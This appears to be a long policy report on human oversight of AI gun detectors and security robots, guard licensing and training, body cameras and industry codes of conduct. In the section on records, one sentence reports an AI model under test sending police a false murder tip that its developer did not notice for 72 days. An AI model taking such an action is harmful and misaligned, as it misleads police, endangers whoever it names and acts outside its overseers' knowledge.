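The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people sustain attention in an experiment reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The task had not become harder, so their attention had declined.

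People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

Baltimore County's reviewers work under similar conditions. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reach them have required a call to the police. If they get about a dozen alerts a day, as Engel's figure suggests, they see one that requires a call at most about once every eight days. The laboratory figures don't transfer directly to trained staff who see each alert separately, but they give reason to worry that a reviewer who has cancelled a hundred harmless alerts will also cancel one that shows a gun.

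Showing reviewers a blank screen between alerts, as ZeroEyes does, avoids part of the problem because they can save their attention for the alerts.

Airports use another remedy: their X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, then displays a message that it was a test. A security provider could do the same with alerts, as long as the test pictures could never reach the police. Reviewers would then see guns more often, and the provider could measure how many of them they miss.

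### Accepting what the machine says

Even an attentive operator can trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It leads operators to miss problems because the machine raised no alert, and to act on alerts that other evidence contradicts.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that told them when something needed their attention, and others had only their instruments. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed to report an event. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of those events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same ones. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although their instruments showed that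 it was wrong.

Wrong advice from a machine can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the supplied rating was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

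People who review alerts face a task similar to the one in this experiment, because they see a picture that software has already labelled as showing a gun. The result may help explain why Omnilert's staff approved the picture of Allen, although the crisp packet may simply have looked like a gun to them. The district's staff saw the same label, knew that Omnilert's reviewers had approved it, and still rejected the alert. They may have been more sceptical because they knew that nearly all earlier alerts had been harmless. Their scepticism helped at Kenwood, but it could also lead staff to dismiss a real gun, which could be fatal.

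A reviewer can check a label more easily with more evidence than a single frame. VOLT, another company whose software searches school cameras, has its reviewers watch a few seconds of video before and after the moment that triggered an alert, according to Education Week (2025). A longer clip could show a supposed gunman reaching into a bag and eating. But VOLT's chief executive described the reviewers' task as making a "quick, split-second decision", which leaves little time to look for such clues. A longer clip also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a mistake, since Kenwood's principal watched the video before she contacted the officer.

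A second reviewer may help less than expected. In another simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the computer failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

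At Foodstuffs supermarkets in New Zealand, by contrast, two employees had to agree on each face match, and staff wrongly approached only nine people in seven months. Perhaps this worked better because each match was a separate question with a clear answer, while the crews had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. But the shops had no comparison group in which one employee checked alone, so the second check may have added little.

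### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that made it.

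One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Much of the public discussion focused on those errors, but automation had also left the pilots with little practice at this kind of flying, and they had to take over after the sensors had already failed.

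Like the safety driver in a self-driving car, a remote operator can be blamed for an accident that their employer helped cause. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

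Some of the public statements about Kenwood fit Elish's pattern. Omnilert said at first that its system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said much the same. If the software worked and the safety team cancelled the alert, the principal seems to be the only person left to blame, even though other people had decided to send her an alert she wasn't supposed to act on and to announce the cancellation in a separate message.

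However, the principal had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests. She did not have to report the alert before reaching the safety staff, and the officers who drew their guns chose to do so. The system's bad design does not excuse everyone involved. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes really wrong, "you have multiple failure points".

Omnilert has faced some blame too. In November 2026 it apologised to the students, who are suing both the company and the county. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* lists the AI as the main cause of the risk. That classification, which a machine produced, leaves out the principal's mistake, just as Omnilert's first statement left out the software's mistake.

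### Whether human oversight can work

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that adding a human supervisor often does little good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and found two main faults. People usually can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong and often overrule it when it is right. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

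The Kenwood case supports Green's second point more than the first. The superintendent defended the software by saying that humans verify its alerts, but the district's reviewers did what they were supposed to do, within two minutes. Omnilert's reviewers remove about 96 per cent of what the software flags, which presumably prevents many similar incidents, although nobody has published how many of the discarded alerts showed real guns.

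The best argument for human oversight is that employers can often fix the causes of its failures. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that supervisors can be effective if they have enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Someone too tired to concentrate would fail the third condition, and someone whose employer rewards speed over accuracy would fail the fourth.

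By this standard, the district's safety team had the facts but too little power over what happened next. An operator with 20 busy robots may be able to stop any of them but have no time to find out which one needs stopping. Even without more talented people, a better route to the police would address the first problem, and more operators or fewer false alerts would address the second.

Other problems are harder to fix. Attention fades even in motivated people, and training didn't help the simulator crews notice what their computer had missed. A client should therefore be wary of relying on one person to notice a rare event on a screen. Human oversight is more promising when the machine prompts a person to answer a specific question, such as whether an object is a gun, and nothing irreversible happens before they answer.

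Green wants governments to keep supervision but prove that it works. Under the proposal, an agency would have to show why an algorithm was appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight was effective. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. A school district could get some of the evidence with a simple test. After warning the police dispatchers, it could send out a staged alert one evening, cancel it, and count how many recipients still tried to call the police.

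## Licensing, training and testing before deployment

Many governments set training requirements for human guards before they start work, though these range from a week's course to nothing. Very few have written comparable rules for security robots or the people who operate them.

### What guards must do first

California's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services (BSIS) registers the state's guards. Applicants must be at least 18, undergo state and FBI criminal record checks and take a course on the power to arrest, according to BSIS's *Security Guard Fact Sheet*. They can do another 32 hours of training after they start work, as long as they finish it within six months.

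The state has since added the appropriate use of force to the arrest course. BSIS's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) also proposed dropping terrorism awareness from the curriculum and extending the course from four hours to eight for guards who work directly for a business. BSIS's *Order of Adoption* (2023) bars employers from assigning guards to work before they complete the course. Guards then need eight hours of training a year, including two on the use of force. CALSAGA, the state's guard-industry association, interprets the rules in its *Training Requirements FAQ* as letting guards do most of those two hours remotely.

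Oregon requires fewer hours of training than California, but more before the first shift. Its Department of Public Safety Standards and Training (DPSST) requires unarmed guards to complete 14 hours, including the exam. People who guard only events and entertainment can qualify through an online course.

In the United Kingdom, the Security Industry Authority checks applicants' identities and criminal records, and most contract guards must pass a course that lasts several days. Since April 2025, guards and door supervisors have also had to pass a refresher course before renewing their licences. A shop that employs its own guards generally doesn't need to get them licensed. Idaho has no statewide licence for guards, so cities and employers decide whether to require any training.

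| Place | Before the first shift | Later | Refreshers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 hours | 32 hours within six months | 8 hours a year |
| Oregon | 14 hours | None | 4 hours every two years |
| United Kingdom | About four days (six for door supervisors), plus first aid | None | A course before each renewal, usually every three years |
| Idaho | No statewide rule | No statewide rule | No statewide rule |

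Training hours are a poor measure of what a guard has learned. Some Showsec staff, for example, had rushed through their terrorism course before the Manchester bombing.

Oregon has a rule that might catch this. Under DPSST's *Private Security Bulletin 2025-1* (2025), an instructor must go through every wrong answer with the student individually, and the student must explain the right answer aloud. If a student scores below 85 per cent, the instructor must either fail them or teach the material again and repeat the whole exam. The rule depends on honest instructors, and in February 2026 Oregon gave itself the power to suspend instructors immediately while it investigates them. DPSST (2026) cited falsified records and shortened courses as examples of what it wanted to stop.

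### Extra rules for armed guards

Oregon's armed guards need at least 24 more hours of instruction, a written exam, and tests of safe gun handling and marksmanship. They must repeat the marksmanship test and take a refresher every year, and the state can suspend them at once if they miss the deadline. DPSST justifies the yearly requirement by "the principles of diminishing skills", which seems sensible for a skill that most guards almost never use on duty.

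California also tries to assess temperament. Before getting a first firearms permit, a registered guard must pass an assessment of "appropriate judgment, restraint, and self-control", according to BSIS's *Firearms Permit Fact Sheet*. To renew the permit after two years, the guard must have passed four shooting tests, each preceded by two hours of training on the use of force and de-escalation.

Such an assessment might have been more relevant to Logan Gimbel, who shot Freddy Nelson in Portland, than the firearms course he took. But nobody seems to have published evidence on how well it predicts which guards will misuse a gun.

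Oregon has changed its rules in two other ways since Nelson's death. It has licensed security companies as well as individual guards since 1 January 2024, and DPSST is taking comments on those rules until 10 December 2026. Licensing companies gives the state some power over an employer that sends out unlicensed guards, as Gimbel's employer did. In April 2026 the state set out which former police officers can use their experience to qualify as guards, and DPSST (2026) accepts only experience from the past four years. That limit is useful, but even recent police experience doesn't guarantee that a recruit can calm people down.

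### Britain's duty to prepare for an attack

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 regulates buildings rather than guards. It is known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, who died in the Manchester bombing, and it should take effect no earlier than April 2027. Places that expect at least 200 people at once will need procedures for evacuating them, moving them somewhere safer inside, locking the doors and telling people what is happening. Most places that expect 800 or more will also have to take reasonably practicable measures to reduce their vulnerability, which can include monitoring the building and its immediate vicinity.

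An earlier draft of the bill would have required specific terrorism training for staff, but the government dropped this requirement before the bill reached Parliament. The procedures still won't work unless staff know them and a warning reaches someone who can start them. In Manchester, the warning did not reach anyone who could.

Venues may buy camera software to help meet the monitoring duty. The Act sets no accuracy standard for this software, so a venue should test it. The test should include the procedure an alert is supposed to trigger, because a fast alert does little good if nobody on duty knows which doors to lock.

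### Whether training changes conduct

The best evidence that training can reduce force comes from the police. *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a course called ICAT in Louisville, Kentucky. The course teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep their distance and talk, especially to people in crisis who don't have a gun. The department trained its patrol divisions one after another in random order during 2019, so the divisions still waiting for training served as a comparison group.

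The training was associated with 28 per cent fewer uses of force, 26 per cent fewer injuries to the public and 36 per cent fewer injuries to officers. These are large effects for a training course, but the study compared only a handful of divisions and relied on officers' own reports. Trained officers might have become less likely to report minor force, though the fall in injuries makes it harder to see this as the whole explanation.

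Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, tested training closer to a guard's everyday work. It taught procedural justice, which means letting people give their side, treating them neutrally and respectfully, and explaining decisions. The researchers randomly chose which of 28 officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, would take the five-day course. The officers then patrolled 120 small, high-crime areas, also divided at random.

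Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly and respectfully. These officers also made about 60 per cent fewer arrests, and their areas had 14 per cent less reported crime than the others. Residents of their areas were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but their opinion of the police's legitimacy did not change significantly. The study included only 28 officers, so a few unusual individuals could have affected the results, and officers may behave better when a researcher is watching.

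These results probably don't apply directly to guards. The procedural justice course took 40 hours, the same as the total training California requires in a guard's first six months, and the officers who took it had already spent months at a police academy. Police officers also often stay in the job for decades, whereas many guards leave within a year, and their employers lose the benefit of the training.

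ICoCA found that guards often receive substandard training, but also that poor working conditions are a significant driver of misconduct and abuse. Training guards to stay calm may do little if they are exhausted from working double shifts.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned security guards to training and then measured how often they used force. The closest is probably a trial in large Toronto bars and clubs (Graham, Osgood and colleagues, 2004, *The Effect of the Safer Bars Programme on Physical Aggression in Bars*). Staff, including door staff, took a three-hour course on preventing and managing aggression, and observers visited on weekend nights before and after. Physical aggression fell compared with bars that didn't get the programme. The benefit was smaller where more managers and door staff had left, which is worrying for an industry with high turnover.

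A large security provider could run a proper trial. Suppose that its guards use force once every two years on average, and that training reduces this by 28 per cent, as in Louisville. With *a* and *b* as the yearly rates without and with training, the number of guards needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect is roughly:

7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)² = 7.84 × (0.5 + 0.36) / (0.5 − 0.36)² ≈ 344

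A one-year trial would therefore need about 700 guards if they all stayed and the incidents were independent. The provider would need more than that, because guards leave and several often take part in the same incident. Showsec had about 4,000 casual workers, so a trial of this size isn't unrealistic.

### What a licence for a machine could require

ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025), which summarises an expert workshop, argues that the law should treat a security service the same whether a company provides it through technology or by traditional means. Since a robot can't take Oregon's exam, its owner can instead show what it does in defined conditions.

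California's firearms permit for guards is a good model for licensing security machines because it is specific. It covers only the calibres a guard has qualified with and the kinds of work listed on it. To add a calibre, the guard needs at least eight more hours in a classroom, a written exam and time on the range. A machine's licence could similarly limit it to the places, times and tasks for which it has been tested. A robot that passed its tests in an empty garage at night would need new ones before it patrolled a shopping centre on a Saturday.

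The Policing Project proposes something similar for police robots. Regulations would specify what each robot may be used for, and an independent body would test whether robots can operate safely near people. Suppliers would have to provide data to support any claims about safety or effectiveness in their marketing. ICT4Peace's *Emerging Technologies and Future Trends in Private Security* recommends that security companies assess the effects on human rights before they deploy autonomous systems, and that they test AI systems rigorously. Neither proposal is law, and neither specifies how much testing is enough.

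The answer depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each run, it will pass *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

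A supplier that demonstrates its robot ten times without a mistake has shown very little. Even 300 perfect runs couldn't rule out a failure every few hundred encounters, and a busy site might have that many encounters in a day. Site tests are good at finding common problems, such as a camera that can't see past a pillar, but evidence about rare problems has to come from many sites over a long time.

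The tests should also include people behaving in ordinary but awkward ways, such as walking towards the robot while looking at a phone, scanning the wrong badge twice or failing to understand its warning. Volunteers should include wheelchair users, people who don't speak the local language and, with suitable precautions, children. Testers should use a dummy where a collision could hurt someone. Physical safety standards can supply some of the test methods.

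The client should first run alert software for a period with alerts going only to reviewers, so that none can reach the police. The reviewers would record what each flagged object was. Meanwhile, staff would warn the police and then carry replica guns past the cameras while the building was empty. If the software flagged 57 out of 60, its detection rate at that site would probably be between 86 and 99 per cent. The client could then publish that range, the number of false positives per camera per month and the software version.

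A trial also needs exit criteria, which the client should write before it starts. San Antonio airport's month-long trial ended with a clear answer, whereas Dublin's ended after nine months without one. A school might decide in advance to end its trial of gun-detection software if any of these happened:

- the software missed more than five of 60 staged replicas;
- reviewers wrongly approved more than one harmless object a month;
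- anyone tried to call the police about a staged alert after reviewers had cancelled it.

The exact numbers are debatable, but choosing them beforehand makes it harder for a school to explain away bad results once it has spent the money.

A guard changes little in the weeks after passing a licensing exam, but a software update can change how an entire fleet of robots behaves overnight. Some contracts let the supplier install updates without telling the client. A licence should name the software version and require notice of changes. The supplier could then run the new version on the recordings from the original tests and compare the results, at little cost, and repeat the live tests if the update affected movement or warnings. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait weeks for this. The supplier could install it first and test it the same day.

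### What operators and alert recipients need to learn

Oregon already licenses alarm monitors, whose job resembles remote robot operation. They take eight hours of instruction, including an exam, and then a four-hour assessment, according to the state's Department of Public Safety Standards and Training (DPSST). Their training hours are close to an unarmed guard's, even though they may never meet a member of the public. This makes sense because a monitor can still send armed police to someone's door.

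The most detailed guidance on training people to work with security technology is a 12-part toolkit by ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank, with support from ICoCA. Buzatu's *From Boots on the Ground to Bytes in Cyberspace* sets out the toolkit for security companies of all sizes. One part, ICT4Peace's *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, recommends different training for different roles, practice through role-play and simulations, and repeated sessions with measurable goals. It also recommends teaching staff what an AI system can and can't do. Its case studies describe invented companies, so the improvements in them aren't evidence that the training works.

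The toolkit also warns companies not to assume that awareness alone will change behaviour. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) found that New York police officers learned about unconscious bias from a day's training, but it found no clear evidence that the training reduced racial disparities in enforcement. Teaching operators that software can be biased may similarly have little effect on which alerts they approve.

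Operators need practice with real decisions. A provider could show them old alerts, some harmless and some not, and tell them after each one whether they were right. They should learn where the cameras have blind spots and how long the video is delayed. They also need to know the local law on detention, because an operator in one state may be steering a robot towards someone in another. The Policing Project recommends that police operators speaking through a robot first say who they are and which agency they work for. The same rule would suit private operators.

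Operators should especially practice calling the police. An operator who has seen "a dark object about the length of a hand" should describe it that way and say if nobody has confirmed that it is a gun. If the operator just reports an armed man, the officers cannot know how weak the evidence is.

People who receive alerts need less training, but a different kind. A principal needs to know whether she should act on a gun detector's alert, how to see whether reviewers have cancelled it, and whom to call if she disagrees with them, but not how the detector works. A ten-minute drill every term would probably teach this better than a long presentation, and would leave the kind of dated record that was missing at Kenwood.

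Some guards will need help with basic skills before they can train as operators. ICoCA reports that many guards lack secondary education or digital skills, and one expert it interviewed said that security staff may not know how to protect the personal data they handle. A company that moves guards from patrols to monitoring screens can't assume that even its best guards will make good operators without substantial training.

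### Whether anyone licenses security robots

South Korea comes closest. Since November 2023 it has let outdoor robots use pavements if they pass an official safety certification and their operators carry insurance. The scheme covers both patrol and delivery robots, up to 500 kilograms and 15 kilometres an hour. The certification covers safe movement among pedestrians, so a robot could pass it and still be very bad at telling a burglar from a locked-out resident.

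Japan has had rules for small, remotely operated vehicles on pavements since April 2023, mainly because of delivery companies. The vehicles may travel at up to six kilometres an hour, and the operator must notify the local public safety commission in advance rather than obtain a licence. Japan also regulates security companies and requires them to train new guards for at least 20 hours, but it doesn't appear to have a special licence for robots that do a guard's work.

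No American state appears to license security robots specifically. More than 20 have delivery robot laws, which typically limit the robots' weight and speed on pavements. These laws generally don't cover a robot that patrols a private car park and carries no parcels.

Some operators may need a licence under older rules. In Britain, anyone who uses cameras under contract to watch the public for security purposes generally needs a public-space surveillance licence, and the law doesn't seem to exempt cameras on wheeled robots. As with guards, a company's own employees are mostly exempt, but the Manchester Arena Inquiry recommended that the government consider extending the requirement to them.

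Commercial drone pilots in the United States need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the exam covers subjects such as airspace and weather, not when to follow a frightened teenager or leave him alone. The Graduate Institute's *Developing Guidance on The Responsible Use of Drones by Private Security Companies*, a student project for ICoCA, found no clear national or international legal framework for security companies' drones and called for stricter operator training.

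## Records, complaints and outside inspection

Tests before deployment catch common faults, but rare failures and deliberate abuse are usually discovered afterwards, if at all. The evidence comes from five main sources, and the people who control them often have a reason to hide what they contain.

| Source | Who usually holds the information | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and automatic logs | The provider, sometimes the client | Anyone who can switch off the camera or delete the file |
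| Incident reports | The provider | The guard or operator who writes them, and managers who don't pass them on |
| Complaints | The provider, the client or a regulator | Whoever receives them |
| Whistleblowers | Current and former staff | Employers, by dismissing or threatening them |
| Audits | The auditor and whoever ordered the audit | Anyone who withholds records or buries the findings |

### Who controls the evidence

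The US Defense Department requires its security contractors to report whenever a guard fires a weapon or someone gets hurt, according to *Private Security Contractors* (2021), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. But the companies are responsible for making their own staff comply. The Blackwater guards who killed a man in Al-Hillah in 2005 didn't report it. A client can catch some omissions by comparing a provider's reports with sources the provider doesn't control, such as hospital records or calls to the police.

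A robot's automatic log is harder to leave blank on purpose, but it records only what the sensors detect. When a Knightscope robot collided with a toddler in Palo Alto, its sensors registered no vibration, so a log of impacts would have missed the collision. Someone also has to read the logs. In July 2026 a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and CBS News reports that the company didn't discover it until 72 days later and took another nine days to tell the police.

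Complaints can reveal harm that no sensor or guard recorded, but people need to know whom to complain about. They can identify a guard by face and often by name badge, but they can't tell who is speaking through a robot. A number painted on the robot would help, as long as the provider also recorded who was operating it at any given time. The complaint then has to reach someone willing to act on it. In Portland, the city never reviewed the complaint reports about its downtown guards.

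Whistleblowers can explain what records leave out, such as how managers talked about the public. They also take the greatest personal risk. Jean Richter, who investigated Blackwater for the State Department, received a death threat and was then ordered to leave Iraq. Robots may make whistleblowing rarer because fewer people see what happens. An operator working alone with eight robots has no colleagues who could report misconduct, unlike a guard who shares a night shift with three others.

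### What changed after Nisour Square

Within three weeks of the shootings in Baghdad, Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, barred Blackwater from escorting embassy convoys unless State Department agents went with them. The Washington Times (2007) reported that she also ordered cameras for the vehicles. A panel then recommended 18 further actions.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Secretary of State's Panel on Personal Protective Services* (2008) reports that the department added 45 agents in Iraq, so that one could accompany most convoys, and put cameras in 191 vehicles. New rules required guards to fire only aimed shots and to make every effort to avoid civilian casualties. Guards took training in Iraqi culture, and the three security companies had to supply some Arabic speakers. A new team of investigators went to the scene whenever a guard fired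 a weapon.

The embassy counted 89 incidents of deadly force in 2007 and one in the first ten months of 2008. That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The investigators looked into 13 firearm discharges in 2008, so the embassy's count must have left some out. But even 13 would be 84 per cent fewer than the 80 incidents in the same months of 2007.

It is much less clear how much of the fall came from the reforms. Embassy officials mainly credited better security in Iraq, especially in Baghdad. Incidents had already fallen from about eight a month to four in the last quarter of 2007, before the new force rules took effect and the department changed its contracts to provide for the cameras. Agents had begun riding with convoys by then, so they may have helped. The department introduced so many changes at about the same time that nobody can separate their effects.

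Other reviews don't settle the question. GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2008) checked whether the reforms were in place, but the reforms were too new for it to evaluate how well they worked. *Field Commanders See Improvements in Controlling and Coordinating Private Security Contractor Missions* (2009), by the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction (SIGIR), relied on interviews with officials, company staff and 19 current and former commanders. They reported better control and coordination, but that doesn't show that abuse fell.

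The agents were also expensive, and according to GAO, the department moved them from other posts, which harmed its work there. In Erbil, an agent on a first assignment worked alone for nine months. The State Department Office of Inspector General suggested that cameras could be a cheaper substitute for an agent in every convoy. A camera helps people judge a shooting later, but it can't tell a guard to stop, as an agent in the convoy can.

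The department rejected the panel's recommendation to put a readable number on each vehicle so that bystanders could report it. Embassy security officials objected, and the inspectors found their concerns persuasive, partly because the department could already track its convoys electronically. The embassy could therefore identify a vehicle after a complaint, but an Iraqi forced off the road by a convoy still had no number to report.

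### How the Pentagon lost track

Starting in 2009, the Pentagon built a system for overseeing security contractors. Regional commands set local rules, contract managers watched daily performance, and outside certifiers checked the companies. In 2021, GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't fully monitored whether these groups were carrying out their duties, because no senior official was responsible for monitoring them.

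The Pentagon couldn't readily identify which of its contractors were security contractors. A search for "security guard" in its records missed eight other job titles. Of the people the search found, about 12 per cent worked for companies that weren't on the Pentagon's list of certified providers. Some of those companies may have been certified but missing from the list, which would also be a failure of oversight.

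Army officials couldn't tell auditors whether they required outside certification for security contractors, including those under a contract worth about $4 billion. One certifier, which had approved more than 40 companies, had nobody at the Pentagon to contact when an incident put a company's certificate in doubt. An earlier Army audit found that one contract monitor in Afghanistan might oversee up to five contracts covering as many as 263 armed people, on top of other duties.

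A former official told GAO that about 30 posts once covered this work and only two remained after a reorganisation. In October 2022 the Pentagon made a senior official responsible for monitoring the system. Other steps were still only planned, according to GAO's follow-up notes. These included a working group to do the monitoring, expected by the end of 2024, and a way to mark security contractors in the personnel database, expected in early 2025.

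### Whether body cameras reduce abuse

Body cameras offer the best test of whether recording people changes how they behave, although most of the research is about police. In *Testing the effects of police body-worn cameras on use of force*, researchers randomly assigned cameras to some of 430 shifts in a large British police force over six months. The odds that officers used force during an arrest were about half as high on shifts with cameras.

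Larger studies are less encouraging. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* combined randomised trials from several countries and found no overall reduction in officers' use of force. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, summarises a review of ten trials in which assaults on officers wearing cameras rose by 15 per cent on average.

The average combined very different results, depending on how officers used the cameras. Where officers followed the rules and kept recording throughout every encounter, they used force 37 per cent less often than officers without cameras, but where they chose when to record, they used it 71 per cent more often.

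This suggests that a camera works better when its wearer can't switch it off. But the researchers randomly assigned only the cameras, and officers decided whether to follow the rules. Those who ignored the rules may have been rougher anyway, or may have switched on their cameras mostly when an encounter was already going badly.

A trial at London's Metropolitan Police found fewer complaints against officers with cameras but no significant change in stops and searches or in arrests for violent crime. Officers may have behaved better. Some people may also have decided not to make a complaint, true or false, because they thought the video would contradict it.

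Researchers have studied private guards far less than police, as Menichelli, Bullock and colleagues (2024) noted in *Policing universities*, their study of campus guards with cameras. The closest randomised trial involved staff at railway stations in England and Wales. In *Reducing Assaults Against Staff Using Body-Worn Cameras (BWCs) in Railway Stations*, Ariel, Newton and colleagues concluded that cameras protected both the staff who wore them and their colleagues nearby. But they measured assaults on staff, so their results don't show whether cameras stop staff from mistreating passengers. Oddly, assaults fell in this trial but rose in the police trials, perhaps because people react differently to being filmed by someone who can arrest them.

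### When the provider keeps the robot's footage

A patrol robot normally records throughout its patrol, and no guard can switch the camera off when an argument starts. In that way, it is like the officers who followed the rules and kept their cameras on. But a camera can restrain only someone who worries about what it will show, and with a robot, that person is the operator.

A police officer's body camera records the officer's voice and often their hands, but a robot's camera films the person in front of it while the operator sits in an office miles away. To judge the operator, an investigator would need a record of what the operator said, the commands they sent, the alerts on their screen and the video as they saw it, including any delay. Without this record, footage might show a robot cornering someone but not whether the operator commanded it to or the software did it automatically.

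The provider's control of the records weakens the effect further. Knightscope may delete its robots' recordings after two weeks, so someone who takes three weeks to find out whom to complain to could be too late. In the dispute over the Palo Alto collision, the company itself described what its video and sensors showed.

Operators may still behave better if their employer reviews the recordings, since the employer can fire them. But the employer has much less reason to look for faults in its own software or staffing. It may also release video that helps catch a thief but not disclose video of a robot following the wrong person.

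Giving the client a copy solves only part of the problem, because the client may want to hide the same mistake. For serious incidents, the contract could require that the video, the operator's commands and the software's alerts go automatically to an outside custodian, such as an insurer or a regulator. It should also set how long the custodian keeps them and require a log of every attempt to delete or edit the originals. An injured person would still need a right to see the material. But keeping everything for years would be a mistake, because most of the people a robot films have done nothing wrong and have an interest in having their footage deleted.

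### Codes and certificates

Several voluntary schemes try to bring in outsiders. They grew largely out of abuses in war zones, and they differ in what they inspect.

| Scheme | Who joins | What outsiders inspect | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document (2008) | Governments, 57 by 2021 | Nothing | None |
| International Code of Conduct (2010) | Security companies, overseen by ICoCA | Members' compliance with the Code, and complaints | Expulsion from ICoCA |
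| PSC.1 (2012) and ISO 18788 (2015) | Companies that pay a certifier | Management procedures and records | Loss of the certificate |

Switzerland and the Red Cross led the drafting of the Montreux Document, which restates the existing duties of governments whose contractors work in armed conflicts and adds recommended practices. For example, a government may not hire a company to act as the officer responsible for a prisoner-of-war camp. The document creates no inspectorate, and little of it applies to a robot in a shopping centre.

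The International Code of Conduct applies directly to private security companies and requires them to investigate incidents, accept complaints and protect staff who report wrongdoing in good faith. Governments, companies and civil society groups jointly run the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which vets and monitors its member companies, certifies some of them and handles complaints. In 2024 it had 64 certified companies, fewer than half of its member and affiliate companies. ICoCA can suspend or expel a company, but it can't fine one or make it compensate a victim, and a company that expects to be expelled can resign first.

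PSC.1, an American standard, and ISO 18788, an international one, set out how a security company should screen, hire and train guards and report incidents. The Pentagon paid for their development. An accredited certifier audits the company's management against the standard. The auditor can confirm that a procedure for reporting the use of force exists and that staff have used it, but isn't present when a guard loses patience and uses force.

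A company that loses its certificate should lose contracts, but only if clients check. Army and Air Force contracting officials told GAO that they couldn't recall the government ever suspending a security contractor or barring one from federal work. The Pentagon's standard clause on these rules covers certain military operations abroad, so it doesn't apply to a company that guards American car parks.

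### Whether certification changes conduct

Certification could improve conduct by forcing companies to write down who does what. A good audit might find problems like the confusion at the Manchester Arena over who checked the mezzanine. But a company could also produce excellent paperwork without changing how it operates.

Comparing certified and uncertified companies wouldn't show whether certification makes guards less violent, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. The number of reported incidents can also mislead, because a company may report a larger share of its incidents after certification. Suppose a company has 20 violent incidents a year and reports half of them. After certification it has 16 and reports 90 per cent. Its reported incidents rise from 10 to about 14, although its guards have become less violent.

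A better study would follow companies before and after certification, compare them with others still waiting for it, and count injuries or complaints using a source the companies don't control. GAO's audit shows only that a major client failed to use certification properly, which is a reason to doubt its effect in practice but not proof that the standards themselves don't work.

### Extending the codes to software

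ICoCA argued in 2025 that its Code already covers technology companies that provide security services. The Code's list of those services is explicitly incomplete, and surveillance falls under one of the listed services, support for security forces. The Code also applies wherever security services carry a risk of human rights abuses, including outside war zones.

This reading of the text is reasonable but has had little practical effect so far. ICoCA acknowledges that nobody had interpreted the Code with technology in mind. It still lists ways for technology companies to join, and procedures for monitoring them, as things it could create. Until these companies join, ICoCA can't investigate or expel them.

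The European industry has written guidance of its own. The Confederation of European Security Services (CoESS) represents 45,000 companies in 22 countries. CoESS's *Charter on the ethical and responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets ten requirements for security companies that use AI:

1. Manage risks for as long as the system is in use.
2. Use trustworthy data and obey data protection law.
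3. Train the staff who oversee the system and let them overrule it.
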